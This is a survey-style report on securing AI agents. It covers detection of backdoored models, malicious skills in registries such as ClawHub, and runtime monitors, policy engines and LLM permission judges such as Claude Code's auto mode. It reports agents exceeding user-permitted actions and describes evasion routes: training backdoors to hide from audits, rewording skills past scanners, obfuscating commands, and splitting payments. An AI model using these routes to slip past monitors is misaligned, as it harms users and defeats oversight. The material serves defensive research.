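*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares several methods for detecting backdoors, using backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. The best method, which compares weights, put a word that named the backdoor among its top ten in 11 of 12 tests. The researchers knew which word to look for, whereas an auditor would have to notice it among unrelated ones. An attacker could hide the backdoor from comparisons of outputs and activations by penalising the model in training for any sign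 of it on ordinary text. Other changes to the training or the weights hid the backdoor from comparisons of weights, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

These tests cover models far smaller than the leading ones. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, concludes that models are growing faster than the defences against backdoors. It also found many detectors extremely sensitive to training details such as the learning rate, which an attacker can choose. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a model from an untrusted supplier has no backdoor. An agent's developer can also check what the model does. The tool-call monitor built by Pallakonda and colleagues caught every upload with a false positive rate of 1.73%, but all the uploads used the same command.

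### How registries check skills and tool descriptions

A skill is a folder that contains a file of plain-language instructions, SKILL.md, and often scripts and data. The agent loads the file when a task seems to call for it, follows the instructions and may run the scripts, using whatever access the agent already has. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) points out that the field where a skill lists tools approves them in advance and does not restrict the skill to them, although it looks like a set of permissions. Of the 6,061 skills whose field the researchers could read, only 770 listed any tools, and 59% of those understated what their files could do.

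A tool's description carries a similar risk, even if the agent never calls the tool, because the model reads every description it is given. If the tool runs on another company's server, the developer can scan the description but not the code behind it.

ClawHub, the marketplace where the security firm Koi found malicious skills, puts every new skill through three scanners. Static analysis searches the text and scripts for dangerous patterns, such as commands that read stored passwords. VirusTotal checks the files with about 70 antivirus engines and looks up the reputation of web addresses. SkillSpector, from the chip company NVIDIA, uses a language model to compare a skill's instructions with its stated purpose and capabilities, and looks for manipulative tool descriptions. OpenClaw, the open-source project behind ClawHub, says an AI judge then weighs all three results and the publisher's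 history, and rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

Skills also depend on outside software. Pandey and colleagues checked whether the packages and accounts that a skill refers to exist, whether the skill specifies a fixed version of each package, and whether a stranger could take over an address the skill relies on. A package that passes these checks can still be malicious.

The remaining method is a trial run. Testers install the skill on an isolated computer, have an agent use it, and record the programs it starts, its tool calls and its network connections. For *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), researchers planted fake credentials to see whether a skill would take them. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) consider trial runs the most accurate source of evidence, but expensive and difficult to use across a whole registry.

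### How many skills are malicious

Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious range from about one in 600 to one in eight. The highest comes from Koi's early audit of ClawHub. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned seven registries with its own detector, reviewed every flagged skill by hand, and reported one of the lower estimates.

| Study | Skills examined | Malicious | How the study decided |
|---|---|---|---|
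| Koi | 2,857 | 341 (12%) | Company's own audit |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 | 206 (0.31%) | Verdict of ClawHub's AI judge |
| *MalSkills* | about 150,000 | 400 (0.27%) | Manual review of 620 flagged skills |
| *Do Not Mention This to the User* | 98,380 | 157 (0.16%) | Trial runs of 4,287 suspicious skills |

The figures confirmed by manual review or trial runs are minimums, because the researchers examined only skills that a first scan had flagged. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub, but its researchers ran out of time to review every skill they had flagged. They noticed that attackers upload many skills at once and republish the same one under new names. A single campaign can therefore raise the rate sharply for a while, which may partly explain Koi's figure.

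Unconfirmed automated verdicts tend to give higher rates. Pandey and colleagues had a language model inspect 6,309 skills from two marketplaces, and it flagged about one in twenty as threats. They had not finished checking those verdicts by hand. They also read 140 randomly chosen skills that the model had passed and found no threats, but the model could still have missed threats in up to about 2% of the skills it passed.

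Existing checks miss some malicious skills. *MalSkills* found 262 previously unreported ones in three registries that already scan their skills. But its detector was wrong about 220 of the 620 skills it flagged, a worse result than on its test set, where malicious skills were far more common. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) pools public collections, including one where malicious skills are also common (3,944 of 7,944).

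### How far the scanners agree

Koc and colleagues at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA compared ClawHub's three scanners on the same 67,453 skills. SkillSpector flagged 49% of them, VirusTotal 8% and static analysis 7%. Only 468 skills were flagged by all three, and 82% of flagged skills were flagged by just one. Any two scanners both flagged at most 10.4% of the skills that either one flagged.

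That last figure overstates the disagreement, because SkillSpector flags so many more skills than the others. It flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged, but even if it had flagged all of them, their overlap would have been only 13.5%. VirusTotal and static analysis can be compared more fairly because they flag similar numbers of skills, and their results still differ. Both flagged 586 of the same skills, compared with about 340 expected by chance.

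The scanners also flag different dangers. Of the 206 skills that the AI judge rated malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 73% and SkillSpector 7%. Of the 25,504 rated suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%. VirusTotal mostly recognises harmful files, while SkillSpector looks for excessive powers and undisclosed behaviour. Koc and colleagues conclude that no registry should rely on a single scanner. Their data can't show which scanner was right more often, because the judge was given the scanners' results and nobody had checked its verdicts in the published data.

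### Combining a registry's verdict with control of each action

Taneja and Weber (2026) argue in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* that even if a registry could perfectly identify malicious skills, the organisation running the agent would still need to know whether a particular action is allowed on its own computers. Their example is a skill from an ordinary software company whose instructions download an installation script and run it immediately. The skill is not malicious, but many organisations would not let an agent do that unattended.

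A proposed gate checks each command just before the agent runs it. The gate compares the command with patterns for 33 classes of action, such as reading credentials or deleting files, and assigns it to the most severe class that matches. It does not use a language model to decide, and the check takes a median of 68 milliseconds. The gate keeps a separate record for each class of action on each resource, such as a code repository. At first it holds every command until a person approves it. After enough approvals in a row, commands of that class can run on that resource without approval. Thirteen classes, including running downloaded code, can never run without approval.

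The registry's verdict would set the starting point. If ClawHub had not rated a skill clean, the operator could require approval for everything the skill leads the agent to do, however good the record. Taneja and Weber have proposed this rule but not tested it.

They also calculate how many approvals should be enough. If an agent's actions go wrong independently at a rate *ε*, the chance of *N* good actions in a row is (1 − *ε*)ᴺ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that *N* clean approvals cannot rule out, which is 26% for ten approvals. Ruling out a rate above 5% takes 59 in a row, and an agent that really failed 5% of the time would need 392 approvals on average to reach that streak, because each rejection resets the count. The product they sell still uses ten by default. The calculation also covers only actions that a person reviewed, and the failure rate may differ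 once the review stops.

They report three measurements:

- Of 29,257 ClawHub skills that all three scanners and the judge had rated clean, 705 contained instructions for an action that many operators forbid, nearly always running downloaded code. One publisher accounted for 506 of them. Taneja and Weber checked 100 by hand, agreed with their detector on 92, and found no sign of malice in those 92.
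- An agent following 39 skills ran 144 commands, and only two appeared word for word in the skills' documents. For 50 commands (34.7%), the class of action appeared nowhere in the document's code. But all 50 fell into the general class for ordinary commands, so the surprises were not dangerous ones.
- An agent working with 53 skills rated clean attempted a forbidden action in 23 cases, and the gate stopped all 23.

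The first measurement supports their main argument well, even without the dominant publisher, because 134 other publishers gave similar instructions. The third is weaker than it looks because the count of forbidden actions appears to rely on the gate's own patterns, so it would omit any dangerous command the gate missed. When Taneja and Weber rewrote dangerous commands in eight other ways without changing their effect, the gate detected an average of 52% per technique. It detected none of the commands that downloaded a program in one step and ran it in another.

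The third experiment also shows how much the result of a trial run depends on its set-up. In an earlier version, the agent attempted a forbidden action with only 4 of 54 skills. Taneja and Weber think the main reason is that its commands didn't run, so it spent its few turns checking its tools and never reached the installation. A registry that tested skills this way would have passed most of them.

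### Later downloads, broad permissions and plain language

Suppose a calendar skill contains one harmless line that has the agent read the latest instructions from a web page. The page contains nothing malicious when the registry scans the skill, and a trial run that day finds nothing wrong. A month later the publisher replaces the page. Comparing the skill's files with the approved version reveals nothing, because the files themselves have not changed. A scanner could flag every skill that contacts the network, but that would flag 31% of the skills Pandey and colleagues examined. A registry could instead require publishers to include their instructions in the package. Otherwise the harness has to treat the page as untrusted text each time the agent reads it, and check the actions that follow.

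**Some useful skills need dangerous permissions.** Koc and colleagues describe one that uses the computer's open login session to copy a user's meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it a risk score of 100, compared with an average of 22 for skills rated clean. The judge still rated it clean because it openly does what its users want. Warnings about data leaving the computer appeared on 2.9% of clean skills and 3.9% of suspicious ones, so such a warning is weak evidence of intent. The judge rated another skill suspicious, although a trusted OpenClaw maintainer had published it, because it could also receive commands through channels that its description barely mentioned. The user of the meeting-notes skill needs a clear list of what it can access and a way to block access to anything else.

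Plain-language instructions may match no known signature. Taneja and Weber found skills whose instructions send messages to an address fixed in the document without first asking the user. These skills contain no harmful file for antivirus engines to recognise and no command for the gate to classify. They tried adding a pattern for data sent to a fixed destination, but dropped it because it matched 4.4% of clean skills. Ordinary online services also send data this way.

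A language model has the best chance of noticing the problem before installation because it can compare the address with the skill's stated purpose. But the attacker wrote the text it reads and can word it to avoid detection. Taneja and Weber cite an experiment in which changing only a skill's wording got it past static and language-model scanners in 36.5% to 100% of cases. If the scanners missed the skill, the email assistant's list of approved contacts would still stop the message.

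## Monitoring and blocking an agent's actions as it works

A runtime monitor is a program that compares each action an agent tries to take with a policy, which may be a set of rules, a record of normal behaviour or a description of what the user wants. For example, a list of approved contacts protects an email assistant only if a monitor checks the list every time the assistant tries to send a message.

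Products sold as runtime protection respond to a bad action in very different ways. Some only record it, while others also alert someone. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service that collects information about the programs an agent starts and reports suspected attacks in near-real time. The service gives a security team findings to investigate but does not stop the action.

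A monitor that enforces its policy can block an action before it happens, or hold it and ask a person. Rolling back an action means reversing it afterwards, where that is possible.

*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) presents an open-source monitor that allows an agent's action, allows it with a warning, blocks it or sends it for review. If the monitor fails, actions go to review instead of running unchecked.

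### What a reference monitor requires

Security engineers have had a standard for such programs since 1972, when James Anderson described the "reference monitor" in a study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor has to meet three requirements:

- It is always invoked, so no action can go around it.
- It is tamper-proof, so the program it controls cannot change it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

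For the email assistant, the first requirement means all outgoing mail must pass through the monitor. The second means the assistant cannot edit the monitor's code or its list of contacts. The third is easier to meet with a short program that compares addresses than with a language model, because nobody can verify how a language model will judge every message.

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes the Open Agent Passport (OAP), a policy engine that meets the third requirement better than most. A policy typically has three to eight rules, which contain only comparisons and list lookups, with no loops. Meeting the first requirement depends on the harness calling the engine before every tool call. Uchibeke assumes that it does, because the engine's algorithm cannot prove it.

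*Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) moves enforcement into the kernel, the core of the operating system. seL4 is a small kernel whose developers have proved mathematically that its code matches its specification. The researchers ran an agent in a compartment with channels only to the functions its task needed. In tests, prompt injections led the model to attempt 2,095 calls to other functions, and the kernel blocked them all. The channels control only which functions an agent can reach, so an agent with a channel for sending mail could still write to anyone unless another program checked the address.

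### One tool call through the monitor

Suppose the user asks for a summary of the morning's mail. One message is hostile and tells the assistant to forward the user's bank correspondence to an outside address. The scanner misses it, and the model produces a call to send the mail. The monitor then handles the call in five steps:

1. Intercept: the harness pauses the call before it reaches the function that sends mail.
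2. Parse: the monitor extracts the tool's name, every recipient, the subject and the body. It has to include the Cc and Bcc lines, or an attacker could hide an address there.
3. Evaluate: it compares these fields with the policy.
4. Decide: it allows the call, refuses it or holds it for the user.
5. Record: it logs the call, the decision and the reason.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, designed a small language for writing such policies. Each rule has a trigger, a condition to check and a response. In that format, a rule to stop the hostile request could be:

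```
rule @outside_recipient
trigger send_email
check !all_recipients_approved
enforce stop
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not". The developer also has to write the function `all_recipients_approved`, which looks up each address in the list of contacts. When the rule stops a message, the harness should ideally return the reason for the failure to the model, so that the model can finish the summary.

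The same rule would stop a genuine first message to a new dentist. Replacing `stop` with `user_inspection` makes the assistant ask the user instead. Neither version prevents the assistant from forwarding the bank correspondence to a colleague on the list.

Parsing is harder for agents that run commands, because the same command can be written in many ways. AgentTrust rewrites disguised commands into plainer ones before checking them, and applies the most severe verdict given to any version.

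### Fixed rules

In tests by Wang and colleagues, AgentSpec rules stopped over 90% of unsafe actions by coding agents, every hazardous action in a set of robot tasks, and every traffic violation in a set of driving scenarios. These results depend on someone writing a suitable rule for each danger. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules instead, they caught 71% of the hazards in the robot tasks and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios.

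Rules are especially hard to write in advance for an assistant whose tasks vary. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a new policy for each task and ordinary code to enforce it, blocking any call that matches no rule. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in Alice's email. At first the policy allows only a search for that email. The list turns out to require reading recent mail and posting a summary on Slack, so the model proposes adding those permissions.

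An injection could trigger a request for more permissions in the same way. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles questions of logic, to determine whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one blocked. If it would, the change needs approval, either from a person or under a setting the developer has chosen. Otherwise, it takes effect automatically. This prevents a manipulated model from widening the agent's permissions on its own, but a careless approver could still allow the change.

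Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking and travel tasks with planted injections. The share of successful attacks fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, and only 6% of policy updates needed approval. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent controls only tool calls, so it does not prevent false statements in the agent's written answer.

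OAP uses policies that people write. It checks whether the agent's credential is active, whether the credential covers this type of action, whether a policy exists for it and whether any rule forbids the call. It refuses the call if any check fails, without running the rest. To test OAP, Uchibeke's company invited the public to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. Under the strictest policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, although participants often convinced the model.

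The contrast is less impressive than it looks, because the strictest policy may have blocked every transfer, including legitimate ones. Uchibeke describes that policy in one place as granting no capabilities and a spending limit of $0, and elsewhere as allowing transfers to approved recipients. Either way, the test shows that persuading the model did not get an attacker past the engine, but it does not show how much useful work the policy would allow.

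OAP also evaluates each call separately, so an agent could split a large forbidden payment into several small permitted ones. AgentTrust addresses this type of problem by looking for seven dangerous sequences, such as reading a file of passwords, encoding it and sending it out. It also uses 170 rules and an optional language model for unclear cases. Yang reports that AgentTrust gave the correct verdict on 95.0% of 300 test scenarios and 96.7% of another 630. Its accuracy on new cases is probably lower than the second figure, because Yang had already corrected the rules after seeing failures on those 630 scenarios.

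### Tracking where data came from

A rule about recipients cannot tell bank correspondence from lunch plans. Information-flow control can, because it attaches labels to data and keeps them as the data move through the agent. Let *S*(*v*) be the sources of a piece of data *v*, and *R*(*v*) the people allowed to read it. When the agent combines *v*₁ and *v*₂ into a new text *v*, the labels become

*S*(*v*) = *S*(*v*₁) ∪ *S*(*v*₂)

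*R*(*v*) = *R*(*v*₁) ∩ *R*(*v*₂)

The new text has the sources of both parts, but only people allowed to read both parts may read it. A simple policy would allow an email only if every recipient is in *R*(*v*) and every address came from a trusted source. The hostile request fails both tests because only the user may read the user's bank correspondence, and the address came from a stranger.

CaMeL, from researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, has one model turn the user's request into a program before it reads any outside content. A second model, which has no tools, extracts details such as dates from untrusted text. The software that runs the program tracks labels on the data and checks them before each tool call. FIDES, from researchers at Microsoft, applies labels for secrecy and trustworthiness to an agent that chooses its steps as it goes. FIDES can keep untrusted text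 in a variable that the planning model can pass to a tool without reading.

Labels can easily become too restrictive. A summary of 40 emails inherits the restrictions on all 40, so the assistant may not be able to send it to anyone. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with payments. A user asks an agent to adjust the rent according to a landlord's notice, which requires changing a standing order to 1,200. CaMeL blocked the correct change along with three wrong amounts, probably because the number came from a file that an outsider could have written. Progent allowed all four changes.

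### Estimating danger from past behaviour

Pro2Guard tries to intervene before an agent reaches a forbidden action. As He and Yu (2026), in *Sovereign Agentic Loops*, describe it, the system models an agent's behaviour as a Markov chain. This is a set of states with a probability of moving from each state to each other one, where the next move depends only on the current state. Let *h*(*s*) be the chance of eventually reaching an unsafe state from state *s*. It is 1 if *s* is already unsafe and 0 if no unsafe state can follow. Otherwise

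*h*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *s*′) · *h*(*s*′)

where *P*(*s*, *s*′) is the probability of moving from *s* to *s*′, and the sum covers all possible next states.

Suppose the assistant, in past runs, drafted a message to an unknown address in 10% of cases after opening the bank folder, and sent private text in 40% of those cases. The risk is 4% when it opens the folder and 40% once the draft exists, so a monitor with a threshold of 20% would step in at the draft. The estimate is useful for recurring mistakes, but an attacker can cause a sequence of actions that never occurred in the past runs. The developer also has to choose the states well, because if "drafting a message" is a single state, a note to Anna and a leak look the same in the model.

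Anomaly detection flags departures from normal behaviour, such as an agent suddenly being denied many permissions, so it doesn't require a definition of an unsafe state. Google Cloud's service combines such checks with lists of known malicious programs and with models that classify scripts. One of its detectors looks for a program that starts a command shell when it normally never does. By default, Google Cloud assigns low severity to several findings about agents, including port scanning and fetching an access token.

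This caution makes sense because unusual behaviour is often harmless. A user planning a wedding may have the assistant email 30 new addresses in a day, which would stand out much more than a theft carried out through one ordinary email to one new address.

### A model that judges the action

A language model can compare an action with the user's request even if no rule covers that action. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code, where a model decides whether to approve each command instead of the user. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan.

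In auto mode, the judge doesn't check read-only actions or edits to files inside the project. For most other actions, it receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the judge into approving something. It also removes tool results, because injections usually arrive in them. The judge's first stage answers only yes or no, and its second stage reasons about the actions that the first one flagged.

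The second stage greatly reduces false alarms but lets more unauthorized actions through. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents, it cut the false positive rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which an agent had exceeded its instructions, it raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The full system also missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out.

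In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A judge monitoring an email assistant could make the same mistake by taking "tidy up my inbox" as permission to delete messages permanently.

Vague requests produce far higher error rates. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 software tasks that deliberately left the permitted targets or level of risk unclear. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went beyond what was permitted. Some of these actions never reached the judge, but the judge still missed 70% of those that did. It also blocked 32% of the permitted actions it evaluated.

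In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks to find out why. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets but doesn't say whose files. The test's answer key permits deleting only the user's own. The judge in Claude Code approved 54% of forbidden actions, the one in OpenAI's Codex approved 93%, and the one in Qwen Code approved 80%. For 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the restriction that made the action forbidden appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read.

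The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch. When the judges evaluated the same actions again, miss rates on those 132 fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and false alarms also fell. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the extra sentence, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 runs. However, the added sentences came from the answer key, and real users would often leave something out.

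Using a stronger model as the judge did not reduce the number of actions that Codex and Qwen Code missed. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the second stage, which counts as a block. With that model, Claude Code also blocked 134 of 224 permitted actions in another test, up from 23.

Removing tool results can also hide information the judges need. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier result. Even with the permitted scope stated, judges in the researchers' common test procedure missed 60% of forbidden cancellations when they could not read earlier results, and 4% when they could. Developers have to weigh that improvement against the risk that an injection in those results will fool the judge.

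Another weakness of Codex's judge was that it sometimes approved actions it had itself rated as poorly authorised. It rates how clearly the user authorised an action separately from how risky the action is. In one run with the scope stated, it approved 16 of 30 poorly authorised, medium-risk actions, usually because they seemed small or reversible.

Auto mode has done better against injections. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded in a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The result does not show how much auto mode contributed, because attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time against the same models without it. The attackers had also developed their attacks on an older Claude model.

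A month later, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published attacks on auto mode itself. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that they succeeded in three or four of five runs, depending on the version. Five runs are too few to estimate a general success rate, but they show that an attacker who studies the system can get past it.

### Asking a person and undoing actions

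Human approval works poorly when people have to give it constantly. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. It also hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with one for a clearly dangerous command. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. Testers stopped about 17% of the commands shown early in a session and about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts.

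The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user, and Anthropic has an interest in the result. The decline within sessions still fits research on alert fatigue. Users are more attentive when questions are broader and less frequent. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. For the email assistant, one question about a plan to archive 9,000 newsletters is likely to get more thought than 9,000 separate prompts.

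Auto mode escalates to a person after the judge has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Until then, the agent receives the reason for each refusal and tries another way to do the task. This limits the disruption from a false alarm, but it also gives a misdirected agent several more attempts.

Rollback can reduce the need for approval. Auto mode lets an agent edit project files without a check partly because the user can review the changes in version control, which stores earlier versions of the files. This safeguard is reliable only if the agent can't change or delete those earlier versions.

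*Shall We Approve?* (2026) presents a system that tries a command in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the environment, before allowing it to run for real. A language model then reads a short report of what changed. In one case, the user asked the agent to deploy a project by running a particular tool. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user requested, but the tool also overwrote the project's source code. The damage showed up in the sandbox, the system blocked the command, and the agent copied the files itself.

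A sandbox can't show what a stranger will do with an email. An assistant could instead hold each outgoing message for a few minutes so the user can cancel it, though this only works if they notice the problem in time.

### The dispute over fixed rules

Uchibeke argues that preventing agents from doing things they can do but shouldn't is a matter of authorisation, not of training models to behave well. On this view, only fixed rules outside the model can be a security boundary, because they hold whatever an attacker writes. An attacker can persuade a model that a transfer is urgent, but persuasion does not affect a program that checks the account number against a list. Crosley makes a similar objection to relying on auto mode. Anthropic itself advises people to review high-stakes infrastructure changes instead of leaving them to auto mode.

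Critics reply that nobody can write rules in advance for everything a general assistant might do. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined security instructions that developers wrote for Claude Code in plain language. An automated classifier matched 16.6% of them to a built-in control that could enforce them, but comparison with human labels suggests that only about a third of those matches were right. Many instructions depended on content or meaning. A permission pattern can block a particular file, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" because it doesn't inspect what the agent is saving.

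Rules also permit harm through allowed actions, and strict ones prevent useful work. Sharma and colleagues measured both effects on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. They offered each control thousands of tool calls that a task did not need and calculated

leakage = total weight of unneeded calls allowed / total weight of unneeded calls offered

The weights run from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that affects money or other people. They also ran the tasks with and without each control. The table shows their results when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policy or judged the call.

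| Control | How it decides | Leakage | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | Model judges each call | 8.1% | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| CaMeL | Data labels and a planned program | 9.0% | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Progent | Model-written rules, updated during the task | 10.3% | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| AC4A | Model-written rules, fixed for the task | 11.1% | 85.6% | 50.5% |
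| Claude Code auto mode | Model judges each call | 30.1% | 92.4% | 89.0% |

The first four leakage figures are too close to rank with confidence. Auto mode clearly left more open, but it is meant to block dangerous actions, not every unnecessary one. Sharma and colleagues were also able to test it only on calls the agent agreed to make.

Safety and usefulness depended on more than whether a system used rules or a model's judgement. Permission Assistant relies on a model's judgement and leaked no more than the rule-based systems. Progent and AC4A both enforce rules that a model writes, but Progent didn't reduce the share of tasks completed, while AC4A reduced it by 35 percentage points. When a list allowed only the tools each task needed, without checking how the agent used them, leakage was 35.5%. A list that also fixed the exact details of each permitted call reduced leakage to 0.2% and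 still let through 91% of the necessary calls. The researchers could write that list only because they already had the solution to every task.

The case for fixed rules is therefore strongest where someone can state the limit in advance, as with a list of approved recipients. A judge can catch some of the harm that such limits allow, such as a reply that reveals too much to an approved colleague, though with error rates like those above. Yang, Zhou and colleagues' experiment suggests that explicit limits also help judges, so writing them down is useful under either approach.

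Delay is a smaller drawback of fixed rules than lost usefulness. Wang and colleagues report an overhead of milliseconds for AgentSpec, and He and Yu's own system, which checks each proposed action against the real state of a cloud service, added a median of 12.4 milliseconds. OAP took 53 milliseconds per check on its company's servers, excluding network time, or about 0.6 seconds over a 12-step task. The approver that reads sandbox reports took a median of 3.2 seconds per decision, which would add about 38 seconds if it checked all 12 steps. The language model took nearly all of that time, and the sandbox added only about half a second to each command it allowed.

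## Which actions a runtime control can see

A monitor can only stop an action that reaches it. If the email assistant can run scripts, a script might send mail without going through the program that checks recipients against the list of approved contacts.

### Coverage and accuracy

Coverage is the share of an agent's actions that cross an enforcement point:

coverage = actions that cross an enforcement point / all actions

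Accuracy is how often the control judges those actions correctly. A control that checks every action and approves them all has full coverage but stops nothing. For harmful actions, the two combine:

share of harmful actions stopped = coverage of harmful actions × detection rate on the ones checked

Incomplete coverage and a low detection rate both contributed to the high miss rate that Ji and colleagues found in their stress test of Claude Code's auto mode. The agents attempted 253 actions that would change something, and 160 of them (63%) reached the judge. Of the 142 that went beyond what the user had permitted, 91 reached the judge (64% coverage), which blocked 27 of those (a 30% detection rate). Auto mode therefore stopped 19% of the forbidden actions, and even a perfect judge in the same place would have stopped only 64%.

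Anthropic leaves some actions unchecked so that routine coding doesn't wait for the judge. Users' settings can also reduce coverage. In June 2026, Anthropic found that nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let certain commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. Auto mode ignores the broadest rules because they would let commands skip the judge.

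Anthropic has improved the judge since Ji and colleagues tested it. After an outside company, Apollo Research, found attacks that got past the judge, Anthropic gave it more information, such as whether a code repository is public. Its miss rate on Apollo's artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The added information doesn't help with actions that never reach the judge.

A reference monitor's first requirement is to check every action, which Saltzer and Schroeder called "complete mediation" in 1975. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) points out that mediation is complete only if the agent cannot act without going through the monitor, so the agent has to be isolated as well as checked.

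### Three views of the same file

A control can sit in three main places. A gateway between the harness and the tool servers inspects the requests that pass between them. A check inside the harness runs just before a tool call, as auto mode's judge does. A sensor in the kernel works at a lower level. A program must make a request to the kernel, known as a system call, to open a file, start another program or connect to a network. On Linux, developers can use eBPF to attach small programs to chosen kernel events, at points called hooks.

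Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, compare what controls in these positions can inspect when an agent reads one file:

| Position | What the control can inspect | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | A request to the tool `read_file` with the path `/data/r.txt`, and the request's headers | The harness's record of the session |
| Harness | The tool's name, the path, and the session and turn in which the model made the call | What the tool does once it is running |
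| Kernel | A process opening `/data/r.txt`, and the process that started it | The tool's name, the session and the agent's purpose |

If an assistant tries to read a bank statement, a check in the harness can compare the tool call with the user's request, and might allow it if the user asked about a payment. The kernel event looks the same whether the assistant is answering that question or following a prompt injection. A kernel sensor also picks up events from unrelated programs on the same computer.

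However, the kernel sensor can observe what a tool does instead of relying on its name. *AgentKernel* (2026), a design for an agent operating system, gives the example of a malicious tool whose arguments pass inspection but which then starts other programs or opens files it never declared. A gateway or a check in the harness would approve the call and not detect what the tool did next.

### Fifteen paths and eight designs

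Developers can overestimate the coverage of their controls. The developer of Anima OS, another operating system for agents, once claimed that all 123 paths through it were checked. In *Governed MCP* (2026), the developer withdrew the claim and disclosed six paths that still had no check.

Toyoda and colleagues built guardscope to test such claims. They listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect and grouped them into nine families, including work inside the harness, programs that the harness starts, direct network connections, calls to tool servers, delegation to other agents, and work handed to a scheduler. They then worked out how eight designs, including one with no control, would handle each path. The table shows how many of the 15 paths have each outcome. "Prevented" means that something other than the control's policy, such as a network block, stops the action.

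| Design | Checked | Prevented | Depends on set-up | Unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Simple gateway | 1 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| Gateway, with direct network connections blocked | 1 | 1 | 4 | 9 |
| The same, with local tool servers also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Harness's own permission checks | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Harness's own checks and a gateway | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
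| Policy engine inside the harness | 5 | 0 | 1 | 9 |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The only path a kernel control can never check is a tool function whose effects stay in the harness's memory, because the function makes no request that a kernel hook could inspect. Checks in the harness cover that path, so they complement kernel controls.

Only the kernel design can see five of the paths. In one of them, an approved program keeps running after its tool call ends and later opens a file. The harness checked the call when it began, but it doesn't check again when the program opens the file. A gateway doesn't see it either, because opening the file sends no request to a tool server.

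Combining controls above the kernel therefore does not cover these five paths. Adding a gateway to the harness's own checks produces two records of the same tool call, one with the session and turn and the other with the request's headers. The extra detail may improve the decision, but an action that crosses neither enforcement point remains unchecked.

Combining controls can still help with the other paths. According to the table, the harness's checks cover five of the 15 paths. A gateway with a network block prevents one more and can cover another four if the developer configures it suitably, so together the controls could deal with ten.

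Coverage also depends on how often an agent uses each path, not only on how many paths a control can see. An email assistant that cannot run code, and whose tools are all on remote servers, might send nearly every action through a simple gateway. A coding agent that runs scripts all day would use many more of the paths that a gateway misses.

### What the measured runs found

To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues replayed a fixed set of 15 actions through a real harness called Pi. They used no model, so every design faced the same actions. The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths.

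Before each run, guardscope sent the control an action it had to refuse, because a control that was still starting up would seem to miss everything. A separate kernel sensor, Tracee, recorded what happened during the run, and guardscope compared this record with the control's log. If the control had logged a refusal but the kernel record showed the action taking place, guardscope reported a failure.

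Seven of the 15 actions were calls to tool servers. The harness's checks and a gateway together covered all seven. The other eight actions took effect without any check. In the gateway designs, blocking direct network connections prevented two actions.

For the kernel position, the researchers used the system presented in *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). It also checked seven of the 15 actions, allowing six and stopping one. All seven were among the eight that the harness and gateway had missed, so the three controls together would have checked 14 of the 15.

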